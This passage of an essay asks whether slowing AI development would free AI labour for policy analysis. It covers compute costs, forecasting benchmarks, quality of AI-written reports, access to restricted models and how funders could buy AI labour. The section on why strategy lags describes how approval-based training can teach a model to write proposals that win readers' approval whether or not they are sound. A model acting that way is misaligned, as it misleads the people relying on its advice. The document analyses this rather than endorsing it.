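The same arithmetic weakens the case for a slowdown as a way to free AI labour. Without any slowdown, a thousandth of OpenAI's inference capacity comes to 20,000 researcher-equivalents, or 200 after the hundredfold discount. Even 200 would outnumber the macrostrategy field. A shortage of chips is therefore not what keeps AI from doing more strategic analysis today, and freeing more of them would not by itself change much. A slowdown could still help by giving people more time to use the labour, or by making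 companies more willing to part with it.

### Who else wants the capacity

Cotra said in the interview with 80,000 Hours that during an intelligence explosion a company might sell its AI labour only at a very high price, because it could use the same chips to train more powerful AI. A strict limit on training or automated R&D would remove that alternative use of the chips. This is the best reason to think a slowdown would help policy analysts get AI labour, but other users would want it too.

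Paying customers are the most obvious competing use for computing freed by a slowdown. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI took in about $6 billion from August to December 2025, while GPT-5 was its main model, and spent about $4 billion on inference computing. Each dollar of inference computing therefore brought in about $1.50, before other costs such as staff. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for tokens also appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A developer would probably have little trouble selling the output of idle research chips.

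The developer might also give up the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. During a long training halt, they could let some contracts lapse, and the cloud companies would look for other customers. Developers also have difficulty redirecting some of the inference capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that when a cloud company hosts a developer's models, the developer may not control those chips.

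Product development would also use some of the AI labour. Under a limit on frontier capabilities, a company could still build cheaper versions of its models, tools for particular industries, or better voice and video features, and its competitors would be doing the same.

A slowdown is also supposed to make room for safety research, and Anthropic's recent delay is a small example. In November the company put off pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, after moving dozens in earlier months. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and Parekh notes that its own models found many of them. OpenAI says it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security.

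These are sensible uses of the time, and they show that companies look first to the safety of their own models and systems when they slow down. Amodei's September essay also mentions time for public deliberation, but neither its three steps nor the five principles of November set aside AI labour to inform it. Chan and colleagues come closer, because they want policymakers to develop safe ways of using AI in policy work and suggest tax incentives, prizes and allocations of computing for beneficial uses that the market neglects. Their example is treatments for neglected diseases, but a government could allocate computing to policy analysis too.

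### Missing commitments and the trouble with quotas

Developers have more reason to use their AI labour for safety research than for policy analysis, but even safety research may get little of it. In Cotra's example, safety gets 100 of a company's 100,000 human-equivalents, or 0.1%. She thought this could happen because the companies say they will use AI for safety but haven't committed to a specific share of AI or human labour. At the decisive moment, they would be under tremendous pressure to stay ahead of their competitors.

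That was in October 2025. Anthropic's commitments of November 2026 do contain numbers, a 14-day wait and a six-week delay, but neither sets a minimum for safety work, let alone for policy analysis. The competitive pressure also remains. Constantin reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Committing a small share of inference capacity to policy analysis would cost an AI company relatively little. If OpenAI had given policy analysts 1% of its capacity from August to December 2025, it would have lost about $60 million of its $6 billion in revenue, assuming that capacity would otherwise have earned the average amount. Giving 0.1% would have cost $6 million. Companies could afford this in the middle of a race, so the lack of such commitments probably has less to do with money than with nobody inside being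 responsible for making them.

Wiblin asked Cotra whether the companies could sign a contract to spend, say, half of their computing on safety, so that none would fall behind the others. Cotra expected serious antitrust problems, since competitors would be agreeing to limit what they produce. Wiblin suggested a legal exception, or having a government coordinate the companies.

A law could impose the share directly, but someone would have to define what counts towards it. Cotra raised this problem for safety research. For example, work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful to customers, so a company could count nearly all of it as safety. Auditors would have to ask each team what it was working on, and regulators would need deep technical knowledge that Cotra thinks they lack.

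A quota for policy analysis would be easier to abuse. A company could meet it with papers arguing for the rules it prefers, and an official who rejected them would be judging political arguments. Even unbiased work might be useless, because a company told to spend 1% of its tokens on policy could generate millions of pages that nobody asked for.

Disclosure looks more workable to me than a quota, but that isn't quite enough on its own.

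Cotra wants companies to report how much human labour, inference and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) goes to safety and how much to capabilities, and to raise the safety share steadily instead of making one huge shift at the end. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standardised reports on AI R&D, including how companies divide their spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Such reports would show whether a slowdown had freed any labour, but someone outside the companies would still have to ask for that labour and have a use for it.

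### The models that already exist

Policy analysts may not need any of the freed capacity. Much of society has yet to adopt existing models, so they could supply much more useful labour even if nobody trained another. In October 2025, Cotra's employer, one of the main funders of work on AI risk, already paid for many grantees' ChatGPT subscriptions, but more than 80% of its grant money still went on human salaries. If an organisation that expected AI to take over much of this work still relied mainly on people, most legislatures and ministries probably had many uses of existing models left to adopt.

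Analysts could also get more out of a fixed model by connecting it to better databases, having several copies check each other's work, or learning which questions it tends to get wrong. None of this requires a new training run, although a broad ban on improving AI systems might prohibit some of it.

The companies that would slow down do not own all the chips. Epoch AI finds that the top developers do not use much of the world's AI computing, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's shares may grow. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about four months behind the best closed models in the first half of 2026. A government could run one on its own computers even if every frontier developer kept its chips. If the slowdown covered only the frontier companies, open models might catch up with theirs, which would help analysts but also undermine the slowdown.

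All this supports the premise that AI labour would remain available, but a slowdown would contribute little to that, because the same models would be available without one. A slowdown would add stability. A parliamentary research office might need six months to test a model on old briefings, find its typical mistakes and train staff to catch them. When developers release better models every few weeks, much of that testing is out of date before the office can use it. With slower releases, the office could spend longer using a model whose faults it knew, provided the model was good enough at policy analysis to justify the testing and training.

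## How well can AI do strategic and policy analysis?

AI now does several parts of policy analysis about as well as skilled people. There is much less evidence that it can choose the right question, which strategic work depends on heavily. AI is often uneven in this way. Cotra told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that AI was already a great help to her friends who do machine learning research, but "much worse" at her own work, which included grant decisions, emails and what she called weird thinking. AI has improved a lot since then, but more at some kinds of work than at others.

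### Finding and summarising evidence

The Living Library's *The End of the Policy Analyst?* describes an early experiment in which language software could not write useful policy briefings on its own. The expert evaluators thought its drafts might still supplement human analysts' work.

By 2025 AI was saving analysts time. PublicTechnology's *Government reveals AI vs human tests for policy reports* (2025) describes a British government test in which researchers carried out one evidence review with AI help and another without it. The AI-assisted review took 90.5 hours and the other 117.75, a saving of 23%. Analysis took 15 hours with AI and 34 without. But choosing which studies to include took 14 hours with AI and 10 without, because the people working without AI had read the papers more closely while scanning them. Analysts who let AI do the reading may have to catch up later, when they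 need to use judgement. A single pair of reviews is weak evidence for the size of the saving, and the models were much weaker than today's.

AI is also good at sorting policies into categories. *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses* (2026) compared a model's coding of policy documents with answers that human experts had given for the same countries. The two overlapped by 84% on policy themes and 85% on policy instruments such as grants or regulations. Their written descriptions differed more, with the model giving more detail about procedures and the experts writing about broader aims and social context. For example, a model might list the steps in applying for a grant, while an expert would explain that the government wants young people to stay in the region. A committee usually needs the expert's kind of explanation more, and the documents may not contain it.

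### Forecasting

Forecasting is the easiest part of strategic analysis to measure, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. An AI forecaster is usually a frontier model plus a program that leads it through a long research process with prompts, tools and advice. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* calls this program a scaffold.

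The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best AI forecasters, or bots, with a team of ten professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question relative to the professionals. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
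| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is tiny. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. But the best individuals are still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

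A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of the best ten. A slowdown might free enough computing power to run millions of copies of a model, but at least in forecasting, a few good systems did better than a large group of mixed quality.

A second comparison found a similar result, but the evidence is weaker. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. One system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the median superforecaster on questions from prediction markets. Those questions often concern novel events, so they test judgement better than the benchmark's other questions, which come from data series such as share prices.

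The human forecasts on ForecastBench date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate statistically to compare them with today's AI. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells human superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats and planned a new round of human forecasts for the autumn. The Metaculus comparison doesn't have this problem, because its professional forecasters compete every season.

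A more serious objection is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price with each market question, so a system can score well by repeating a good price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested scored worse than the price they were given, and that none clearly beat it after a correction for the number tested. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) examined 25 rounds of the benchmark and found that frontier models added almost nothing to a liquid market's price, with no improvement over two years. In the one round for which human forecasts were public, superforecasters added far more.

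Strategic analysts need a forecaster that can do well without a market price to draw on, because there is no busy prediction market for questions such as whether China would let American inspectors put equipment in its data centres. The best evidence that AI can do this comes from its predictions of experimental results, for which there is also no market.

Eva Vivalt, an economist at the University of Toronto, gave AI models the plans that researchers publish before they run a study and asked the models to predict, without web access, how large the effects would be. She used only studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) covers 1,459 questions from 36 papers. Nearly all the studies were randomised trials, except those on school phone bans and on restrictions on buying sugary drinks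 with food benefits.

The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error in predicting an effect was 0.053 standard deviations, or about five points on an exam whose scores have a standard deviation of 100 points. Guessing the average effect from the other papers would have given a median error of 0.082. Astra's mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight, was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for guessing that average and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. The models also estimated their uncertainty well. Their 80% ranges contained the true result about 80% of the time and were wider for effects that were harder to predict.

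Vivalt's main comparison is with simple statistical rules, so the result doesn't show that AI beats an expert in education policy. Newer models also improved less than one might expect. On the same recent papers, the squared error was 0.030 for GPT-5.1 and between 0.021 and 0.024 for the five later models. Still, governments often have no trial to consult when they want to know whether a job-training scheme will work, and a forecast this accurate costs almost nothing.

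The most important questions in AI strategy are less suited to forecasting than questions about elections or interest rates. Governments can't run randomised trials of treaties. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody can be calibrated directly on the arrival of AGI, since it happens at most once. People have also done poorly on the closest measurable questions. In an experiment from 2021 to 2023, both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and one group of superforecasters missed by the widest margin. Matching superforecasters is therefore a lower standard in AI strategy than in those other areas.

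### Quantitative modelling

AI agents can now carry out a whole empirical study, from cleaning the data to writing up the results. The economist Serafin Grundl compared the code and write-ups submitted by agents with those submitted by human researchers. Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026) reports that two OpenAI agents came first and second, an Anthropic agent third, and the humans last.

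The three judges were also AI models, and two of them, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, were the models behind competing agents. The ranking was the same when Google's Gemini judged, so the result doesn't come only from models favouring their own work. But AI judges might all reward the same qualities, such as thorough documentation, and overlook the same errors.

Project APE, at the University of Zurich, uses AI to write complete evaluations of public policies, because governments never rigorously evaluate most of them. *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) describes how an AI judge compares each paper with published research from top economics journals, without being told which one AI wrote. The project also swaps their order, in case the judge prefers whichever comes first. It is testing whether AI can produce research that another AI rates as highly as the best journals'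 work, and its creators explicitly disclaim any use of the papers for policy, according to *Project APE*.

These studies start with a question that analysts can answer with data. To find out whether a minimum-wage rise reduced employment, for example, an analyst can use wage and employment figures from before and after it. No data exist yet on what happens after a limit on automated AI R&D, so the analyst has to build a model from assumptions. AI can do the mathematics for that model too, but there is no published result to compare it with.

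### Comparing options and finishing the report

In tests, human judges have favoured AI even on questions with no single right answer. In a study quoted in *Eventually the steam drill always wins*, law professors compared answers by AI models with answers by their colleagues. They preferred those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, about 76% of the time. They judged 3.4% of its answers harmful to a student's learning, compared with 1% to almost 40% for individual professors. This task is closer to policy advice than a mathematics test is, but professors can check a short answer about contract law in a way that nobody can check a recommendation on AI treaties.

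There is less direct evidence on policy reports. The Polish Agency for Enterprise Development and SWPS University compared AI-generated policy evaluations with expert-written ones, and *Can AI Write Better Reports Than Experts?* presents the result as proof that the AI-generated ones can be better. The account is promotional, so it deserves less weight than Vivalt's or Metaculus's figures.

Someone has to set objectives before analysts can compare options. Researchers tested ChatGPT on this task in a 2025 study in the journal *Decision Analysis*. It could suggest viable objectives for organisations and policymakers, but the overall quality fell short unless people intervened, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *GenAI Falls Short Unless Humans Intervene, Study Finds* (2025). The gap may have narrowed with newer models. But a missing objective does more damage than a weak paragraph, because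 every later comparison omits it.

The broadest measure of finished professional work is the Remote Labor Index, the share of real, paid freelance projects on which an AI agent's work is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%.

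Freelance projects resemble policy reports in that the agent has to read a brief, use several kinds of files and tools, and deliver something complete that a client would accept. An agent that often fails to produce a usable architectural drawing would probably also fail to produce a usable forty-page report with charts and a cost model. But a freelance client generally knows what they want and can see on delivery whether they got it. A committee that wants advice on verification may not know which question to ask, its members want different things, and it could take ten years to find out whether the advice was good.

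AI scores much higher when a task is clearly specified. In autumn 2025, agents completed less than 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index, but on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, judges preferred Claude Opus 4.1's work or rated it about equal to a professional's 47% of the time. *New AI Economics Brief Issue 1* describes GDPval's tasks as well specified. Much of strategic analysis is turning a vague worry into a well-specified task, so neither score measures how well AI can do that work.

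### Choosing the question and forming new concepts

David Demitri Africa, who works on AI alignment, looked for numbers on this ability in March 2026 and described the evidence as "Thin!" *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) divides research into four categories: carrying out a specified task, doing open-ended technical work, turning a fuzzy concern into a precise question, and judging which directions are worth pursuing. Africa thought AI could roughly double people's productivity at making questions precise, by proposing twenty versions for a person to choose from, but expected no larger change within 18 months. Africa expected the fourth category, strategic judgement, to be automated last.

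An experiment on research ideas helps explain why this ability is hard to test. According to *AI Sounds Right. That's the Problem*, blind reviewers rated AI's research ideas above those of human researchers. Then 43 experts spent more than 100 hours each carrying out the ideas, and the AI ideas lost their advantage. If the experiment had ended with the reviews, it would have seemed to show that AI was better at choosing research questions. Models have improved since, but asking experts whether a new model's ideas sound good could mislead in the same way.

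In one project, Anthropic's models far outperformed human researchers on an open safety problem. That result doesn't settle how well AI can do strategic and policy analysis either, because the models had a performance score to raise, which meant someone had already decided what counted as progress.

Some AI strategy researchers suggest that AI may automate strategy within existing concepts before it can devise new ones. For example, policymakers for years measured how dangerous a training run might be by the number of arithmetic operations it used. An AI system given that measure could compare a hundred possible thresholds and estimate how many companies each would affect. But developers now get much of a model's ability from letting it work longer on each problem and from having it help with research on its successor, so training thresholds matter less every year. Somebody has to notice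 that the measure no longer fits, because an AI asked only for the best threshold would answer that question very well but have no reason to examine the measure itself.

If this suggestion is right, people can prepare by working on concepts now. A good concept would let them use far more AI labour later, while AI could redo almost any calculation they made today. But the suggestion is a guess about the order in which AI will gain abilities, and that order has often been unexpected.

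### Why strategy may lag behind code and mathematics

Training rewards good answers, so models improve fastest on tasks where good answers are easy to recognise, such as writing code that runs or proofs that software can check. Cotra expects AI to do worse the further the work is from machine learning and software engineering, and said that AI for policy design, negotiation and moral philosophy "just may not be that good".

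Her explanation was that a person can read an AI's white paper, find it convincing and press the thumbs-up button. Enough of this feedback trains a model to write white papers that people like. The person never tries out the plans, so their approval doesn't show whether the plans would work.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model writes 100 policy proposals, 20 of them sound, and is rewarded for each one a careful reader approves. If the reader approves 80% of the sound proposals and 60% of the others, 16 sound and 48 unsound proposals are rewarded, so only a quarter of the rewards go to sound work. Now suppose the model writes 100 programs, 20 of which work, and is rewarded for each one that passes automatic tests. If 99% of the working programs and 2% of the others pass, about 93% of the rewards go to programs that work. Much of what the model learns from the policy rewards is therefore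 how to win the reader's approval, whether or not the proposal is sound.

More readers won't catch an error if they all share the same blind spots. Waiting for real outcomes could reveal it, but that takes too long. A developer can test millions of programs in a day, whereas a treaty signed this year might show by 2035 whether its inspections work. Even then, if nobody had cheated, we couldn't be sure whether the inspections had prevented it or no country had wanted to cheat.

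In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought (2026) divides alignment work into empirical, conceptual and direct work. Empirical work is designing and running experiments. Conceptual work is understanding what people should aim for and how to measure it. Direct work makes a particular system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data. He expects automated AI researchers to be good at empirical work almost by default, since it needs nearly the same skills as improving AI. He considers conceptual work harder to automate because there is no verifiable signal of progress, and thinks the same is true of macrostrategy.

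He also counts benchmark design as conceptual, although researchers usually do it as part of their experiments. AI can run a thousand experiments on a monitoring device, but their usefulness depends on whether people have specified a good measure of how well the device works.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith similarly sorts tasks by how people check the results. Tasks that aim to raise a numerical score are the easiest to check. Ordinary empirical science is harder, but people have a good record of evaluating it. Conceptual research is harder still, because people can often check it only by thinking about it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues worry that AI doing such "fuzzy tasks" could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even when it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Writing a policy report also involves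 many fuzzy tasks.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of Carlsmith's essay thought he had separated conceptual work from empirical work too sharply. The commenter had looked up how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain chemicals and found very different numbers. Making sense of them took concepts as well as measurements. If ordinary science depends this heavily on conceptual work, then AI that does it well must already have some conceptual skill, which would be good news for using AI in strategy. Otherwise, the dependence is a reason to doubt that AI will automate science as soon as people expect.

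### Could AI learn the missing skills?

The lag may not be long, because developers could use automated AI R&D to fill the gaps in AI's abilities, as Cotra suggests. Cotton-Barratt suggests that people could start by collecting examples of good conceptual research for training, extracting more information from existing research, building scaffolds, or writing benchmarks for AI researchers to aim at. Tom Davidson argues in a Forethought paper that a shortage of training data would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. Forethought has also published a paper recommending investment in data for tools that improve human judgement.

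Carlsmith thinks automated empirical research could also help here. AI could run many experiments on how to check conceptual work, such as planting subtle mistakes in arguments and measuring how often each review method catches them. Researchers could then try to raise that rate.

But someone has to write the benchmark, and if designing measures is conceptual work, AI systems can't do it well until they have the skill that the benchmark is supposed to teach them. People would have to supply at least the first good measures, and a benchmark that rewarded white papers for being plausible would make matters worse. Past decisions offer some help. A trainer could give a model the documents that officials had in an earlier crisis and ask what would happen under each option. The model has probably read how the crisis ended, though, so a fair test needs decisions made after its training data stops,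 as in Vivalt's study. There are few such decisions, and researchers can observe only the outcome of the option that officials chose.

The speed of recent progress is a stronger reason for optimism. A year before the Metaculus result, bots trailed professionals by 20 points. In 2025, the forecasting writer Robert de Neufville argued that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. The following August, when bots held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition, he withdrew that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). He now works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but anyone can check the competition's public leaderboard.

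AI has improved even faster at mathematics. In March, Africa used the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, as a sign of how far AI had to go in open-ended work. The best model at the time solved 37.5% of it. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% by September. Africa had listed a sudden transfer of reasoning skill between fields among the things that could upset the forecast.

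Both examples, however, come from forecasting and mathematics, where answers can turn out right or wrong. Fast progress there is weak evidence about fields without such answers, but it is still useful because forecasting what each option would lead to is a large part of comparing them. AI will probably keep improving quickly at the parts of strategy that people can turn into forecasts, calculations or literature reviews. Any estimate of how quickly it will improve at the rest is close to a guess.

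### One policy question, step by step

To verify the joint American and Chinese limit on automated AI R&D, the congressional committee in the earlier example could fund either better surveillance by intelligence agencies or monitoring equipment inside data centres. The monitoring equipment needs China's consent.

**Gathering the evidence.** AI can read the published work on both methods in an afternoon, sort it, and list each source's claims about cost and detection. Someone with a security clearance has to add what the intelligence agencies know. Someone should also call the engineers building the equipment, because problems with prototypes are rarely published.

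**Building a model.** Suppose surveillance by the agencies would have a 30% chance each year of catching a secret violation, and the equipment would have a 70% chance. The committee wants to catch any violation within two years. Surveillance would succeed with probability 1 − 0.7² = 51%, and the equipment, if China allows it, with probability 1 − 0.3² = 91%. If *c* is the chance that China consents, the equipment is the better choice when 0.91*c* > 0.51, or when *c* is above about 56%. AI can build this model in minutes, then build a much more detailed one and test thousands of combinations of assumptions. The 30% and 70% are invented, and in a real report an expert would have to defend them.

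**Forecasting consent.** The conclusion now depends on *c*. AI can break it into smaller questions, such as whether the two governments will hold talks by June, and forecast those about as well as a professional. It can't be nearly as reliable on *c* itself, because *c* concerns an agreement that doesn't exist yet. A diplomat who has negotiated with Chinese officials may have information that no model has had access to. If the plausible range for *c* is 30% to 80%, it includes the 56% threshold, and the report should make that clear to the committee.

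**Checking the question.** The comparison above is flawed because the agencies would keep watching whether or not anyone built the equipment. The committee should ask how much the equipment would add. If the two methods miss violations independently, the chance that both miss one in a given year is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the chance of catching it within two years is 1 − 0.21² ≈ 96%. With a 50% chance of consent, funding the equipment raises the overall chance of detection from 51% to about 73%. Under the original model, the committee would have rejected the equipment, because the chance of consent was below the required 56%.

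A current model would probably find this flaw if an analyst asked it to look for one. Other possible mistakes in the framing are harder to settle. The committee might care more about getting both countries to sign than about catching cheats. Highly sensitive equipment could then be the wrong choice, because China might fear that it would reveal trade secrets. Or the equipment might measure how busy the chips are, while the agreement restricts what they are used for. AI can list such possibilities, and the list may well include some that the analyst missed. A person still has to judge which of them should change the report, because no test would show whether the AI chose well.

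**Weighing the outcomes.** A false accusation could destroy the agreement, and a missed violation could be far more dangerous. AI can show what the committee should fund for any weighting of the two. The legislators have to choose the weighting, even if AI becomes much better at analysis, because they answer to voters for the result.

AI can draft a ten-page report, including the charts and cost table. An adviser who knows the committee would then cut the proposals that Congress can't fund this year and check the claims that the recommendation rests on.

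The human steps might take only a small part of the total hours, but they limit how much the AI labour can achieve. If AI instantly did the work that now takes 80% of the hours, the same analysts could produce five times as many reports. At 95%, they could produce twenty times as many. Running millions more copies of the AI would not raise either figure, but shortening the human steps would, for example through a reliable way to check an AI's judgement about framing.

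## What would outside organisations need in order to obtain and direct the labour?

A research institute that wanted a thousand AI analysts to compare ways of verifying a US–Chinese limit on automated AI R&D could probably buy the labour today. It would have more trouble getting the spending approved and deciding what the analysts should do. During an intelligence explosion, the labour could also become hard to buy, because developers might keep their best models to themselves or want the chips for their own research.

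### Access to the best models

A new model may at first be available to only a few organisations, as Claude Mythos Preview was. In April 2026 Anthropic feared that the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely, so it gave access only to selected organisations, which used it to find weaknesses in software. This programme, Project Glasswing, included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, along with roughly 40 other organisations responsible for critical software (Fortune, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations in June, and each had to meet its security requirements first. NATO was reportedly among them (9to5Mac, 2026).

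Anthropic chose organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A policy institute would not have qualified. Anthropic said it would next add infrastructure providers, maintainers of open-source software and safety testers, a list that also omits policy analysts. Jonah Weinbaum and Arthur Tellis of IFP wrote in May that even the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends critical American infrastructure, still had no access weeks after the release.

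Analysts probably lost little from this restriction. It concerned hacking, which they rarely need, and it was short. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June, about nine weeks after the first announcement. But Anthropic expects to face similar decisions as other abilities improve. Analysts would lose much more if a developer held back a model because it was dangerously good at persuasion or planning. A nine-week delay would also matter more if AI were advancing several times faster.

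A company might also withhold a model to stay ahead. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that this depends mainly on competition. A company with close rivals has to sell its best models to earn money and satisfy investors, while one far ahead might give up the revenue and use the models to build better ones in secret. She expects the leading companies to be within about a month of each other when AI starts to automate much of AI R&D, so outsiders could still buy access then. She is much less sure about what would happen after that, because accelerating growth widens the gaps between companies.

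Suppose two companies follow the same path, one of them three months behind. If capability on some scale doubles every twelve months, the follower always has about 84% of the leader's level. Now suppose the first doubling takes twelve months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The follower still has about 84% of the leader's level after the leader's first doubling, but only 50% after the third and 35% after the fourth, by which time the leader has much less reason to sell.

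A slowdown that prevented this acceleration would therefore help outsiders get access, as long as it did not also delay the release of finished models. That access may help policy analysts more than the chips the slowdown would free.

Outside organisations could negotiate for access before the gap opens. A foundation might sign a contract that gives named institutes the newest model as soon as the developer's own staff can use it for ordinary work. Glasswing, which has a list of approved users, security conditions and a defined purpose, offers a template. IFP also wants companies to publish how their internal models compare with the ones they sell. Outsiders would then know how large the gap was, but they still couldn't use the internal models.

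No contract would protect outside organisations from a government order like the one that suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An institute that depends on one model should know how to do the same work on other models, including an open-weight one.

### The price of computing

AI analysis is cheap at ordinary prices. Suppose a developer charges $10 per million tokens, a figure made up for easy arithmetic. If a working day of AI labour takes 500,000 tokens, it would cost $5. With the hundredfold allowance for discarded drafts and repeated checks, a useful day of policy analysis would take 50 million tokens and cost $500. Weinbaum and Tellis put the full cost of a technical employee in the US government at about $350,000 a year, or roughly $1,500 per working day.

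If computing became four times as expensive, a day of the AI's work would cost $2,000, and the institute might do better to hire people. Cotra suggests that a foundation guard against a steep rise in computing prices during an intelligence explosion by owning assets that gain value when demand for computing rises.

The foundation could buy chips, rent them to businesses in normal times, and take them back when it needed AI labour. Alternatively, it could buy shares in Nvidia or other companies whose fortunes depend on AI. If computing became more expensive, the shares would probably rise too, and the foundation could sell them to pay the higher price.

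The table shows how the second hedge might work for a fund that holds half its money in such shares. The last two columns give the AI labour the fund could buy, as a percentage of what it could have bought at the start.

| Price of AI labour | Price of the shares | Fund all in cash | Fund half in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as high | Four times as high | 25% | 63% |
| Four times as high | Twice as high | 25% | 38% |
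| Four times as high | Unchanged | 25% | 25% |
| Half as high | Half as high | 200% | 150% |

The hedge works only to the extent that the two prices move together. Share prices reflect profits expected over many years, and they could fall in a financial panic just when computing was scarcest. The last row could describe a strict training limit, which might reduce both the demand for chips and the value of chipmakers. The hedge would then lose money, but AI labour would be cheap, so the fund could afford the loss.

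Shares are also useless if the developer won't sell at any price. Owning chips doesn't fully solve this, because the foundation would still need a good model to run on them. Cotra notes that it might have to make a deal with a developer to get the latest one. The developer would then have to trust the foundation with the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), which a thief could copy. IFP expects spies and rival companies to want the weights more as AI research is automated, and recommends that the government develop common guidelines for protecting them and test those guidelines in a secure facility. Few foundations could match that protection. Foundations could instead run open-weight models on their own chips, which would at least guarantee them some labour.

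A policy institute has a further reason to be careful with AI shares. If government restrictions on AI would cut its endowment by a third, readers could fairly ask whether that had influenced its advice on them. A separate foundation could hold the shares and pay the computing bills, but the institute would still depend on a donor that owns AI shares.

Outside organisations could get computing power from public programmes instead of buying it. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) describes a new centre that will expand researchers' access to computing power. The centre is meant to support AI development, so policy analysts would benefit only if its rules also let them run existing models there.

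### Paying for AI instead of people

Cotra thought that within a few years AI might be better than most of the people Coefficient Giving funds. If so, she thought, the foundation should spend most of its grant money on AI labour instead of salaries, which took up most of it at the time. She wanted the foundation to track its AI spending separately, so that staff could see whether AI's share of spending was rising as fast as AI was improving.

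A funder that pays for inference has to judge whether the applicant's questions are worth answering and how the applicant will check the answers. Cotra said that from 2015 to 2022 most of the foundation's decisions on technical safety grants rested on rules of thumb, such as whether the applicant was a good researcher who cared about AI safety. That can work when the grant pays a salary, because a good researcher can take two years of funding and work out what to do with the time. But AI credits produce nothing until someone sets a task, and every applicant can buy the same models. Paying for inference also lets the funder start the work within a day, multiply it by a hundred if it goes well, and stop it without dismissing anyone.

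Foundations are not set up for decisions of this kind. At Coefficient Giving, a fairly junior employee usually finds a grant and persuades a manager, who persuades someone more senior, through two to four layers. Four layers at two weeks each would take eight weeks, about 15% of a twelve-month intelligence explosion. Cotra also pointed out that nobody would trust a junior employee to start a billion-dollar purchase of AI labour, so the foundation would need a different process, and she didn't know what it would look like.

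Funders can move faster in an emergency. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, hundreds of people lost grants that its foundation had promised them. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, invited them to apply, and Cotra, who had never made a grant before, made about 50 in roughly six weeks. At that speed, she couldn't look deeply into any of them. Later she spent much longer on a single programme to test what AI agents can do, which gave applicants detailed instructions and made $25 million of grants. A funder that wrote similar instructions for AI policy analysis in advance could combine some of that care with the speed of the emergency round.

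Wiblin worried about the opposite mistake. He imagined a foundation that saw early signs of an intelligence explosion and spent $10 billion on AI labour, only for the explosion not to continue. He thought the fear of this could make donors hesitate for a long time.

The fear is reasonable, because AI labour bought early is expensive. If the price of a given level of performance falls at least ninefold a year, which is the lowest estimate in Chan and colleagues' paper, $10 million spent a year from now will buy at least as much as $90 million spent today. But the analysis may be worth much less if Congress has voted by then. Large early purchases therefore make sense mainly for questions with a deadline.

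Donors could also commit in stages. An institute might spend $100,000 now on testing AI against its own past reports, with an agreement that another $5 million follows within a week if experts can't tell which reports are better. The board would agree on the threshold before the emergency, so nobody would need to decide during it whether the explosion was real. The test could mislead them, though, because experts may prefer the AI's report for how well it reads.

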